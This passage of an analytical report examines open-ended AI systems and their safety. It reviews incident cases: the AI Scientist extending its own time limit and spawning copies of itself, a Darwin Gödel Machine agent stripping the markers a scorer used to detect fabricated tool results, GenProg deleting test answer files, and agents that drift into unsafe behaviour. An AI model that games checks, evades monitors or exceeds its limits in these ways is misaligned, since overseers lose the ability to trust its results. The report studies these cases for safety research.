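An early system shows how this differs from both passive data and open-ended search. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) gave a language model mathematical statements of varying difficulty, without proofs. The model searched for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The researchers retrained the model on each proof it found, which helped it prove harder statements. After eight rounds, it solved 41.2 percent of a set of competition-style problems, compared with a previous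 best of 29.3 percent.

The model's own attempts supplied new training data, so the data were not passive. But people had chosen all the statements, and the hardest ones resembled the problems in the final test. The system had a fixed objective, which was to find valid proofs, and it had no way to select other questions as more interesting.

The forecast therefore has no clean test. Laboratories may have moved to reinforcement learning because passive data were bringing smaller gains, or only because they had found a second method that was worth the money while the first still worked. To tell these explanations apart, a laboratory would have to publish a series of large models that differed only in how much passive data and computing power went into them.

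Learning from attempts and their results has become a central part of training, which supports one of Hughes and colleagues' points. There is less support for their belief that the fastest path to superhuman AI combines foundation models with open-ended algorithms, because reinforcement learning on problems chosen by people has already improved models a lot, and nobody yet knows its limits.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

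The largest test case so far came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from a model it had not released. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. One claimed result is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

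It is still uncertain how many of the results are correct. About 42 percent of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 number theory manuscripts. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

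Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results. But according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group said its involvement was not a validation.

A formal proof also needs some human checking, because Lean can establish that a proof is valid but not that it proves what the accompanying paper claims. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem does not correspond to OpenAI's paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

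#### Novel to whom?

If even half the results hold up, the model has produced a great deal that was new to mathematicians. But it is not always clear how much of the novelty came from the model. In 2025, GPT-5 found solutions that were new to one reader of the literature but had already been published. After OpenAI claimed a result on soficity, a problem in group theory, the mathematician Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that people had already made progress on the problem in two recent papers. Two mathematicians who had worked on Navier–Stokes accuse OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denies.

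Novelty also varies between results. In late October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. After the manuscript became public, Peter Woit of Columbia University, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), called the announcement a publicity stunt and said he saw few of the new ideas that the problem needs. Woit is a severe critic, and he was giving his first impression of a 1,147-page manuscript.

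#### Can mathematicians learn from them?

Several experts could not follow what they read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal editor. Others were less negative, and one noted that the papers he had looked at cited earlier work better than before.

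A result can be hard to understand because it is badly written, even if its ideas are within human reach. OpenAI has promised clearer papers and workshops to explain the major results, so some of the difficulty may be temporary. The company also says that its disproof of the unit-distance conjecture has already inspired further work. That would be good evidence of learnability if the further work used the ideas in the proof, and not merely the fact that the conjecture is false.

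The results seem to build on one another. The sign error affected three manuscripts because two of them relied on a construction in the third. The October release included a claimed proof of the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI claimed a proof for any number of dimensions. A mathematician who had seen the first proof would probably have been less surprised by the second, although this alone doesn't show that reading the first one helped.

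In late November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a claimed proof that VP is not equal to VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem about the limits of computation. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independent programs had checked Anthropic's formal proof, but that no full review by mathematicians was on record. It also reports that many of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are arrays of numbers. If so, the models have produced a reusable method, which is closer to a stepping stone than to a solution to an isolated problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded that, for the first time, he felt a proof that P is not equal to NP might not be far off. He revised his expectations after the results, as a learning observer should, but it is too early to say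 whether his predictions have improved.

#### Who chose the problems?

The manuscripts are relevant to whether superhuman AI needs open-endedness mainly because of how their problems were chosen. If people wrote all 4,000 problems, then a system can make many discoveries without setting its own direction. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Sutherland, quoted by Engadget, advises treating this as unverified until other people can use the model.

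Some mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself. They doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of questions so specific or that went against what experts believed. OpenAI has not published the prompts and, according to Infobae, did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If they are right, the model was doing part of what open-ended search is meant to do.

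The defenders' best argument is that a list of problems runs out. A model that solved every problem people gave it would need new ones, much as AdA needed richer tasks. People could keep supplying them for a long time, as mathematicians always have, but then human judgement would be the open-ended part of the system. An AI that outdid people at all of research would have to choose good questions as well as answer them. Mathematics is a field where an AI can do unusually well without choosing its own questions, because there are centuries of recorded open problems and a computer can check many of the answers. A biologist has to wait for an experiment, and the result may not show which question to ask next.

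## Does being unpredictable by design make such systems unsafe?

Hughes and colleagues warn that open-ended systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design", which makes them hard for people to guide. This unpredictability follows from their definition of open-endedness, but whether a system is dangerous also depends on what its products can do, how quickly they change and whether anyone is watching. In their 2020 paper on safe open-ended AI, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman examine what such systems reward. A more recent paper tries to state the danger in the same mathematical terms as the definition.

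### Three levels of incentive

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective, which is what the builder of an open-ended search wants, from the explicit incentives the builder sets up to drive the search. The ideal objective might be a general intelligence that benefits people, and it includes safety even if nobody writes that down. In ordinary training, the builder can turn the objective into incentives almost directly. Someone who wants an accurate classifier, for example, rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentives are closer to a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something good. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents also have their own incentives, which may differ from both the ideal objective and the explicit incentives.

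Ecoffet and colleagues use biological evolution as an example, treating it as if someone had started it to produce a beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection with that aim, yet evolution produced human beings. Humans don't devote themselves to having as many descendants as possible. They have desires, such as hunger and sexual desire, that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce but no longer serve the same purpose where food is plentiful and birth control is available. Ecoffet and colleagues note that in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

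Things can go wrong between any two levels. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its bag and collect the same dirt forever, because the reward didn't capture what its designer wanted. An agent can also learn a proxy that works in training but fails when its surroundings change, as hunger did. Ordinary training has both problems, but Ecoffet and colleagues argue that open-ended search makes them harder to solve because the builder's influence is so indirect. They compare the builder to an economic regulator, who sets the rules but doesn't design the products.

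### Should agents stay faithful to the search?

Research on AI alignment usually tries to make the reward capture what people want and the agent pursue what the reward captures. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that in open-ended search it may be better for agents to go beyond their explicit incentives, as humans did. Reason evolved because it helped people survive, but people then used it to question their own desires and to pursue justice, love and knowledge. A society that cared only about reproduction would have dropped most of this as inefficient.

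I think this is right about the explicit incentives. If survival and reproduction are just a means of producing intelligence, nobody should want the resulting agent to care only about them. Such an agent would make a poor assistant, and a capable one would be dangerous. The builder wants agents that share the ideal objective, regardless of what the search rewarded.

But an agent that abandons the explicit incentives could end up with almost any others. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss the orthogonality thesis, the view that any level of ability can go with almost any goal. The usual example is a superintelligent machine that turns the universe into paperclips even though it understands how pointless this is. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that agents might be more likely to reach moral views like ours if there are objective moral facts that can be discovered by reasoning,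 a view called moral realism that philosophers still disagree about.

The evidence from evolution is also biased, because the people who think the departure went well are products of it. They would probably approve of whatever values they ended up with. If the ideal objective had been to produce as many descendants as possible, a species that invented birth control would be a clear case of misalignment.

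Unpredictability by design conflicts with ordinary alignment, because an overseer who shut down every agent that departed from its explicit incentives would also shut down those that departed in a good direction. To let only those continue, the overseer would need another way to recognise good values. Ecoffet and colleagues leave the problem open and say they offer "few confident recommendations".

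Human attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and it took only 30 generations to breed foxes for tameness. But an attempt to increase honey production led to killer bees, and cane toads released in Australia did great damage without solving the problem they were brought in for. The breeders could choose again in every generation, whereas nobody could take back the toads. This suggests that people can sometimes control a process they can't predict, as long as they can keep intervening.

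### A safety certificate that expires

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, take over the Hughes definition and add a measure of harm. Let $M_t$ be what an observer knows after seeing $t$ artifacts, and let $h(A_{t'})$ be the harm that a later artifact does. The observer's estimate of the risk is

$$R_t(A_{t'})=\mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'})\mid M_t].$$

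The artifact is acceptably safe at time $t$ if this estimate is no higher than a threshold, $\epsilon$. Certification fails if

$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*})>\epsilon.$$

Suppose an inspector examines a system that designs molecules and estimates that next month's designs will be within the limit but next year's will not. A certificate based on next month's designs would mislead anyone who relied on it a year later.

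Sheth and colleagues make several other claims about open-ended systems. They support them in different ways:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Later artifacts become harder to predict | A derivation from the novelty condition, with an extra assumption about probabilities |
| A system that looks safe now may not be safe later | A formula for this kind of failure, but no proof that open-ended systems must fail |
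| Alignment can drift as the system changes | A similar formula and reports of incidents |
| People will struggle to trace or reproduce what happened | Informal argument |
| Speed, novelty and safety trade off against one another | Assertion, with one example |

They concede that alignment failure is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone", because it also requires some notion of human values. The formula for certification likewise requires a notion of harm, which neither of the Hughes conditions includes. If all of a system's artifacts are harmless, the estimated risk stays at zero however novel they become. A system can also fit the formula without being open-ended. For example, a car's brakes can be safe this year and too worn in five years.

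The formula also describes a milder problem than the one that worries Sheth and colleagues. Both estimates are based on $M_t$, so the inspector already expects the later artifact to be too dangerous and could put an expiry date on the certificate. It would be worse if she wrongly estimated that next year's designs were safe. To describe that case, the formula would have to compare her estimate with the actual harm, or with the estimate of someone who knew more. Open-ended systems might well cause such mistakes, but this formula doesn't show that they do.

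### Drift and traceability

The evidence for drift comes mainly from self-evolving agents, which change their own memory, tools or other components as they work. *SEABench* (2026) compared evolved agents with unevolved ones over 3,435 attempts each. The evolved agents had 1,105 safety failures (32 percent) and the unevolved ones had 833 (24 percent). In 514 cases only the evolved agent failed, and in 242 only the unevolved one did.

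The evolved agents were also better at completing tasks in all but one of the combinations tested. An agent that gets further with a task has more opportunities to do something unsafe, so greater ability may explain some of the extra failures. Whatever the cause, a user who deploys the evolved agent still faces those failures.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that agents became less safe even when they learned only from harmless tasks, in experiments of up to 800 steps. This suggests that a system can become less safe without continually inventing things. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a simpler mechanism, in which an agent keeps changes that score well and so may keep some that violate a safety constraint the scoring leaves out. The survey adds that usefulness and safety don't necessarily conflict.

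Sheth and colleagues argue that traceability is a problem because small early differences can have large effects later, making it hard to reproduce a result or find its cause. This is plausible for agents that act on the internet, where nobody can restore the same conditions. It is less convincing for systems with an archive. The Darwin Gödel Machine records the lineage of every agent, and Picbreeder's records let researchers trace a picture of a car back to a picture of a face. A lineage helps researchers decide where to look, even though it doesn't explain why an agent behaves as it does. Researchers who train one large network on a fixed objective may have less evidence to work from.

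### Two supposed impossibilities

According to Sheth and colleagues, an open-ended system can't maximize speed, novelty and safety at once, and improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. It reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, while its registry of add-on skills grew to over 5,400 entries and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. Rapid growth and poor security occurred together, but without a comparison to a similar registry that grew slowly, the example doesn't show that the growth caused the poor security.

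"Necessarily" is too strong in any case, because a trade-off between speed, safety and novelty is unavoidable only when a system is already doing as well as it can on all three. A developer who replaces a slow, inaccurate safety check with a fast, accurate one improves both speed and safety without giving up any novelty. Sheth and colleagues also recommend that developers decide openly how much risk to accept in each application, which is easier to defend. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) makes the related assertion that the mechanism that would make an advanced system open-ended would also make it hard to constrain, but it describes its framework as mainly conceptual.

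Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, offer a formal argument for a different impossibility. They claim that a society of AI agents can't evolve continuously, remain completely isolated and stay safe. In their model, the agents train on text that they generate themselves, with no correction from outside. Let $\pi^*$ be the human standard of safety and $\Theta_t$ the state of the agents after $t$ rounds. Isolation means that the next state can depend on the standard only through the current state. A standard theorem then gives

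$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1})\le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t),$$

where $I$ measures how much information one thing carries about another. A photocopy of a photocopy works the same way, since it can't recover details that the first copy lost.

However, the two sides of the inequality can be equal. It shows that isolated agents can't regain lost information about the standard, but it doesn't show that they must keep losing it. They could also have all the information and still fail to act on it.

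Wang, Li and colleagues' other mechanism is more convincing. Agents that train on a finite sample get no direct reinforcement for behaviour the sample misses. If one output in 1,000 shows a particular kind of caution and the agents train on 500 outputs, the chance that none of the 500 shows it is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61 percent. Over many rounds, rare but important kinds of caution could disappear.

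Even if the argument is sound, it applies only to isolated systems, not to ones in which people regularly correct the agents or supply new data. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), which appeared nine months later, still treats it as an open question whether a system can stay safe without any human input.

### What novelty allows an inspector to conclude

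The numerical examples in this part are this report's own, except for the result by Scrivens. They show how much novelty and learnability imply about safety.

Novelty requires the observer's expected error to keep rising, but it doesn't have to rise without limit. Suppose that the expected loss is

$$\ell(t,T)=1-\frac{1}{T-t+1}.$$

The loss is 0.5 for the next artifact, 0.9 for the ninth one ahead and 0.99 for the ninety-ninth. It rises with $T$ and falls with $t$, so both conditions hold, but it never reaches 1. Weather forecasts are roughly similar. A forecast for next week is worse than one for tomorrow, but a forecast for a distant date needn't be much worse than the average for the season. The limit of 1 is reassuring only if a loss of 1 still means knowing something useful.

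It also matters when the observer makes the prediction. The random walk from the coin-tossing example passes the Hughes test, although it shouldn't. An observer predicting the total after 100 tosses has an expected squared error of 100 before the first toss, but only 1 after seeing 99 tosses.

Suppose that a total of 20 or more is dangerous and that the inspector accepts a 5 percent chance of danger at any given check. Before the first toss, the chance that the total will be at least 20 is about 3 percent after 100 tosses and 17 percent after 400, so the walk passes the inspection for toss 100 and fails the one for toss 400, as in Sheth and colleagues' formula. But an inspector who watches every toss can stop the walk at 19, so that it never reaches 20, which shows that continuous oversight can work perfectly even when a one-time certificate fails.

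This works because the steps are small and the inspector can stop the process in time. Suppose instead that the steps grow, so that step $n$ has a variance of $n$. The expected squared error in predicting the hundredth total is 5,050 from the start and 100 from the step before. For the thousandth total, it is 1,000 even from the step before. This walk is also novel and learnable, but one more step could carry it far past any safety margin. Learnability guarantees that watching for longer improves predictions, but they may still not be accurate enough for the inspector to stop the process in time.

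#### When the inspector makes mistakes

A real inspector will sometimes misjudge a step. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studied a system that proposes changes to itself and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. Let $\delta_n$ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step $n$, and $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ the chance that it accepts a safe one. Ideally, the total risk would stay finite while the system could go on improving forever:

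$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n<\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\mathrm{TPR}_n=\infty.$$

Scrivens proves that, under certain assumptions, a gate that judges changes by features that safe and unsafe changes share can keep the risk down only by becoming so strict that it eventually rejects almost everything. One assumption is that $\delta_n$ falls at least as fast as $1/n^p$ for some $p$ greater than 1.

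The effect is large even over a finite period. Suppose that the scores of safe and unsafe changes form two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. If the gate evaluates a million changes and the values of $\delta_n$ may add up to no more than 1, its chance of accepting an unsafe change can be only one in a million at each step. The best possible gate would then accept about 87 out of a million safe changes. Scrivens estimates that a gate that could prove changes safe would accept about 500,000.

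This seriously limits continuous oversight, but not every kind of it. The theorem counts every accepted unsafe change as a permanent loss, whereas a real overseer might notice a mistake and reverse it. The main results also assume that the two bell curves stay the same, which seems unlikely in a system that keeps producing new things. And a proof of safety requires someone to specify in advance what counts as unsafe, which is difficult for novel artifacts.

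#### Loss and probability

Sheth and colleagues' derivation of unpredictability contains a mistake. They assume that a lower loss means that the observer gave the artifact a higher probability. This is true of any single prediction under the log loss, which is $-\ln p$ when the observer gave probability $p$ to what actually happened. They then apply it to averages, where it can fail:

| Probability that the observer gave to the artifact | Expected log loss | Expected probability |
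|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.300 |
| Either 0.9 or 0.01, with equal chances | 2.36 | 0.455 |

The second case has both a higher loss and a higher average probability. Leaving out probability and saying only that the expected loss rises would fix the mistake, but it would just restate the novelty condition. The example also doesn't make the system any safer. An inspector should worry most about the artifact she had given a probability of 0.01, and the log loss reflects this better than the average probability does.

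#### Unpredictability from the theory of computation

*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) derives unpredictability without using an observer's prediction loss. It considers systems that follow a fixed, computable rule and defines strong open-ended evolution as growth in complexity without significant drops. Its measures of complexity give low values to random strings, so noise doesn't count as complexity. The paper proves that if an algorithm could always determine when such a system is adapted to its environment, there would be a limit on how far the system's complexity could grow steadily. Strong open-ended evolution therefore requires this question to be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case.

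This result is much stronger than rising prediction error, but it has limited bearing on safety because it is about adaptation and complexity rather than harm. Anyone can still find out what state the system will be in at a given time by running it for that long, and an undecidable question can be easy to answer in most of the cases that matter. The theorem also assumes infinitely many possible states, so it doesn't cover a system that runs within a fixed amount of memory.

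### Unpredictable artifacts and unpredictable harm

People often can't predict what a system will produce but can predict how much damage it could do. No expert could foresee all of AlphaGo's moves, but the worst that any move could do was lose a game of Go. In the notation of Sheth and colleagues, if every possible artifact has a harm of at most $\epsilon$, then

$$R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon$$

for all $t$ and $t'$, because an average can't exceed the largest value. The system can be as novel as it likes and will never fail certification.

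A system can be safe even if the space of artifacts it can produce is large. There are infinitely many possible melodies, and a system that composed them could keep surprising people without becoming more dangerous. The risk depends on the worst artifact in the space, including what people might do with it. A protein design does nothing while it is on a screen, but someone could make the protein. Hughes and colleagues warn of such dual-use discoveries and say that the danger is greater when a system acts immediately on its environment.

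Unpredictability is a much stronger reason to expect danger from some systems than from others. POET's walkers can't leave their simulation, and their worst failure is to fall over. An agent that writes and runs its own code on a computer with internet access can have far more effects, and nobody can list them all. Researchers often give systems more freedom because narrow ones run out of new things to produce. That added freedom can also remove the limit on harm, although it doesn't have to.

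A system's artifacts can become less predictable without its harms becoming less predictable, because observers can score the same system on different things. A student may score a chemistry system on its methods, and a safety inspector on the toxicity of its molecules. The methods could keep surprising the student while the toxicity remained easy to predict. The inspector would have good reason to worry if the system were open-ended under her loss, but its being open-ended for the student wouldn't prove that it was open-ended for her.

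A system can be predictable and still unsafe, for example if it produces the same poison every day. Predictability is useful mainly because an inspector who knows what a system will produce can refuse to run it.

### Is training on a fixed objective more predictable?

Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward makes it possible to predict that high-reward behaviour is more likely than low-reward behaviour. That is correct, but someone can predict a high score and still know little about how the system will achieve it. The designer of the vacuum cleaner could have predicted that it would collect plenty of dirt without expecting it to puncture its own bag. Researchers call this behaviour specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated measure in a way the designers did not intend.

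A system trained toward a fixed goal can also be unpredictable. AlphaGo was trained only to win, yet Hughes and colleagues credit it with the same novelty from which Sheth and colleagues infer unpredictability. Observers could predict that later versions would play better, but not which moves they would choose.

Evolution is another case which suggests that a fixed incentive is not enough to make a process predictable. Its incentive has always been survival and reproduction, but what it took to survive and reproduce changed, and those changes led to surprises. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the history of life were replayed, human-level intelligence would probably not appear again. Ecoffet and colleagues report that the evidence so far is mixed.

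A search without a set objective can also have a predictable result. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, novelty search nearly always reached the goal, while rewarding robots for getting closer to it rarely worked. After watching a few runs, an observer could have predicted that the next novelty search would succeed, even if they couldn't predict where any particular robot would stop. An observer who expected the robots rewarded for getting closer to reach the goal would usually have been wrong.

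A fixed objective has advantages for safety. Engineers can examine it before training starts and ask which undesirable behaviour would score well. They won't think of everything, but they know what the system is being trained to maximise. In an open-ended search that keeps creating new tasks, they would have to ask the same question about tasks that don't exist yet. A fixed objective also gives training a natural place to stop, after which people can test a system that no longer changes. This advantage comes from stopping, so it disappears if the system keeps learning after release.

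Ecoffet and colleagues suggest an experiment that could test the difference. Researchers would run a search for a set time, then make several copies and continue each with different random choices. The further the copies diverged, the less predictable the search would be. Researchers could use the same test to compare a search for novelty with training on a fixed reward, keeping the world, agents and amount of computing the same. If they also recorded harm, such as how often a robot damaged itself, they could see whether novelty makes harm harder to predict or only behaviour.

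## What has gone wrong in systems of this kind so far?

Most of the documented failures are specification gaming, and they did little harm beyond wasting computing time and producing some misleading results. For a long time, researchers in artificial evolution shared such stories by word of mouth. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts, the most striking of 90 submissions, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often it does.

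### Falling creatures and organisms that played dead

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, along with the small neural networks that moved them. He wanted creatures that could move across land, so he scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that simply fell over, which counted as fast movement, and some added a somersault to go further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

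A better measure can have its own loophole. Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump and scored them by the height of their centre of gravity, and some runs produced motionless towers. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose off the ground. Some very tall creatures scored almost ten times better than before. When he watched them, he saw that they were long poles with heavy heads, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

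GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. In one experiment, the tests compared a candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. Many perfect scores suddenly appeared, but the researchers inspected the programs by hand and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and without them the test gave every candidate full marks. The researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the scoring or forbidding certain behaviour.

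Open-endedness can't explain any of these cases, because all three searches had a fixed objective and a flawed measure of it. A case from Charles Ofria's research comes closer to open-endedness. His digital organisms copied themselves and competed for resources, much like the programs in Tierra, with no fitness function to set a target. Ofria wanted to study how they coped with frequent mutations, so he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, he tested the mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent.

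Replication rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. He changed the inputs to match those of the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up replication, and the organisms then evolved to perform them only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

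Ofria's system had no fitness function, but this neither prevented specification gaming nor caused it. His test deleted organisms that replicated quickly, while quick replication was still an advantage outside the test, so organisms that slowed down only during the test left the most descendants. Any process that repeatedly uses the same test for selection could have the same problem, whether or not it has a goal.

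### The AI Scientist and its time limit

The AI Scientist, the system that writes machine learning papers, had a time limit for each experiment. When experiments ran over, it sometimes tried to extend the limit in its own code, in one case from two hours to four, instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, its code kept launching new copies of itself until a person had to step in. A third run filled nearly a terabyte of storage because the system saved its progress after every small update. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports these incidents and reports that the system had "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning little separated its code from the rest of the computer.

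The developers gave a more reassuring account to Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) for *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the 2018 collection, with 26 cases from across machine learning. The developers describe a "controlled sandbox" and say such attempts are currently easy to spot and patch. Clune worked on both papers, so this isn't an outsider's assessment. A later paper on the same system, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), still mentions minimal sandboxing and attempts to extend the time limit. Its wording is nearly the same as in 2024, so it may describe the old runs, but it doesn't suggest that the developers had fixed the problem.

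Of the three incidents, only the change to the time limit looks like specification gaming. The other two look like ordinary bugs, since neither helped the system finish its work. Bugs were common. In an independent test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) found that coding errors stopped work on five of twelve ideas. One experiment that did run was meant to compare four settings but used the same one throughout.

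These accounts give no evidence that the search for new research ideas made the AI Scientist change its time limit. A coding agent with one assigned experiment and the same access could have done the same. Automation probably made the problem harder to catch, because the system produced hundreds of papers in about a week, too many for anyone to check closely.

### A perfect score from the Darwin Gödel Machine

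The Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents that edit their own code, gamed a measure in a side experiment. The language model inside the agents sometimes wrote that it had run a tool, such as a set of software tests, and made up the results. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to evolve agents that didn't do this, and scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three programming tasks. The agent's code added markers to the record whenever a tool ran, and the scoring program treated any such marker in the model's own text as a sign that the model had made up a tool result.

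Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 out of 2 by getting better at detecting invented tool use and removing it from the output. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect invention, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The model could still make up results. Zhang and colleagues traced the perfect score to a single modification in the agent's recorded lineage.

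The researchers had already hidden the scoring program from the agents during self-editing, because they saw more gaming when it was visible, though they don't report how much more. Hiding it was not enough, because the agents could still edit the code that produced the record. The later experiments with hyperagents kept the evaluation fixed, but they would have the same weakness wherever an agent controls what the evaluation reads.

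This experiment used an archive, but its objective was as fixed as GenProg's. A system that always modified its best agent could have found the same trick, and nothing would then have led it to try anything else. The archive preserved the agent that legitimately scored 1.67, but it also stored the one with a false score of 2, and the Darwin Gödel Machine favours high scorers when it chooses parents.

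### When variety is the flawed measure

Open-ended searches often reward variety, either alongside performance or instead of it, so variety has to be measured too. ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles, uses MAP-Elites to fill an archive with puzzles that require different combinations of ten skills. If each skill is either needed or not, there are 1,024 combinations. One language model writes a puzzle and its solution, and a second labels the skills the puzzle requires, which determines its place in the archive.

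In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that listed impressive skills to simple, unrelated code. The second model copied the list from the comments instead of examining the code. This filled most of the archive, so ACES appeared to have produced a wide range of difficult puzzles. The researchers fixed the problem by showing the second model the code without the comments. Dharna and colleagues describe the comments as lies, but the account doesn't establish intent to deceive, and the result can be explained by misleading comments filling the archive more easily than difficult puzzles did.

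This case is the most closely connected to open-endedness, because the system gamed the measure of variety itself. A milder example may be the grey patterns in the AI version of Picbreeder, which scored well for variety but meant nothing to people. So rewarding novelty or diversity instead of performance doesn't remove specification gaming.

Rainbow Teaming, another system that uses MAP-Elites, was meant to find a wide range of prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, so that developers can correct it. A classifier estimated how likely each answer was to be unsafe. The search found prompts that worked, but also prompts so unusual that the classifier labelled safe answers as unsafe. Because the search made new prompts by altering those in its archive, these false successes became starting points for later prompts. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues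 that a judge was harder to fool when it compared answers instead of scoring them. Any search that tried to raise the classifier's score could have exploited the same error, so the variety in the archive wasn't the cause.

### Do agents become less safe as they learn?

An agent can also lose safe behaviour as a side effect of learning something else, without exploiting a measure as in specification gaming. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested this in agents that changed their memory, workflow, tools or underlying language model. The table shows how two coding agents responded to harmful requests before and after such changes. The last column shows the effect of adding a short instruction to treat memories as references rather than rules, or to pay attention to safety.

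| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, from three rounds of coding tasks | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory, from three rounds of coding tasks | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Way of working, over 20 rounds | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Way of working, over 20 rounds | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

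The first agent's memory contained strategies for fixing software, not harmful requests, so the drop in refusals is a real side effect. The second agent was already unsafe before it changed. After the change, it made three attempts at each request and selected the best, and the selection step sometimes picked a detailed harmful answer over a harmless one. If each attempt independently had a 36.3 percent chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8 percent of the time, close to the 5.6 percent that Shao and colleagues measured. Attempts at the same request aren't independent, but selecting the most complete of several answers may explain much of the drop.

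Shao and colleagues also tested models trained with Absolute Zero, in which a language model sets and solves its own problems, and found that all of them became less safe. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten, safety fell gradually. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level. This is the experiment closest to open-ended training, but it compares each model only with earlier versions of itself. Without a model trained for equally long on problems chosen by people, the experiment can't show whether setting their own problems made the models less safe or whether any further training would have.

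Memory can also lead an agent to serve the wrong goal. In 40 test cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance, Shao and colleagues gave agents a record of past actions and their ratings. The agents often repeated whatever had earned good ratings, even when it harmed the user or the company. On average, 71.8 percent of responses were unsafe, compared with none when the same models had no memory. The researchers wrote these memories, so the result shows that a misleading history can cause unsafe responses, but it doesn't measure how often agents acquire one.

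In a separate simulation, the agent's memory built up over 100 rounds of customer service. The agent behaved well until about round 60, when its safety fell sharply. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. Researchers tested the agent on only ten questions at a time, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

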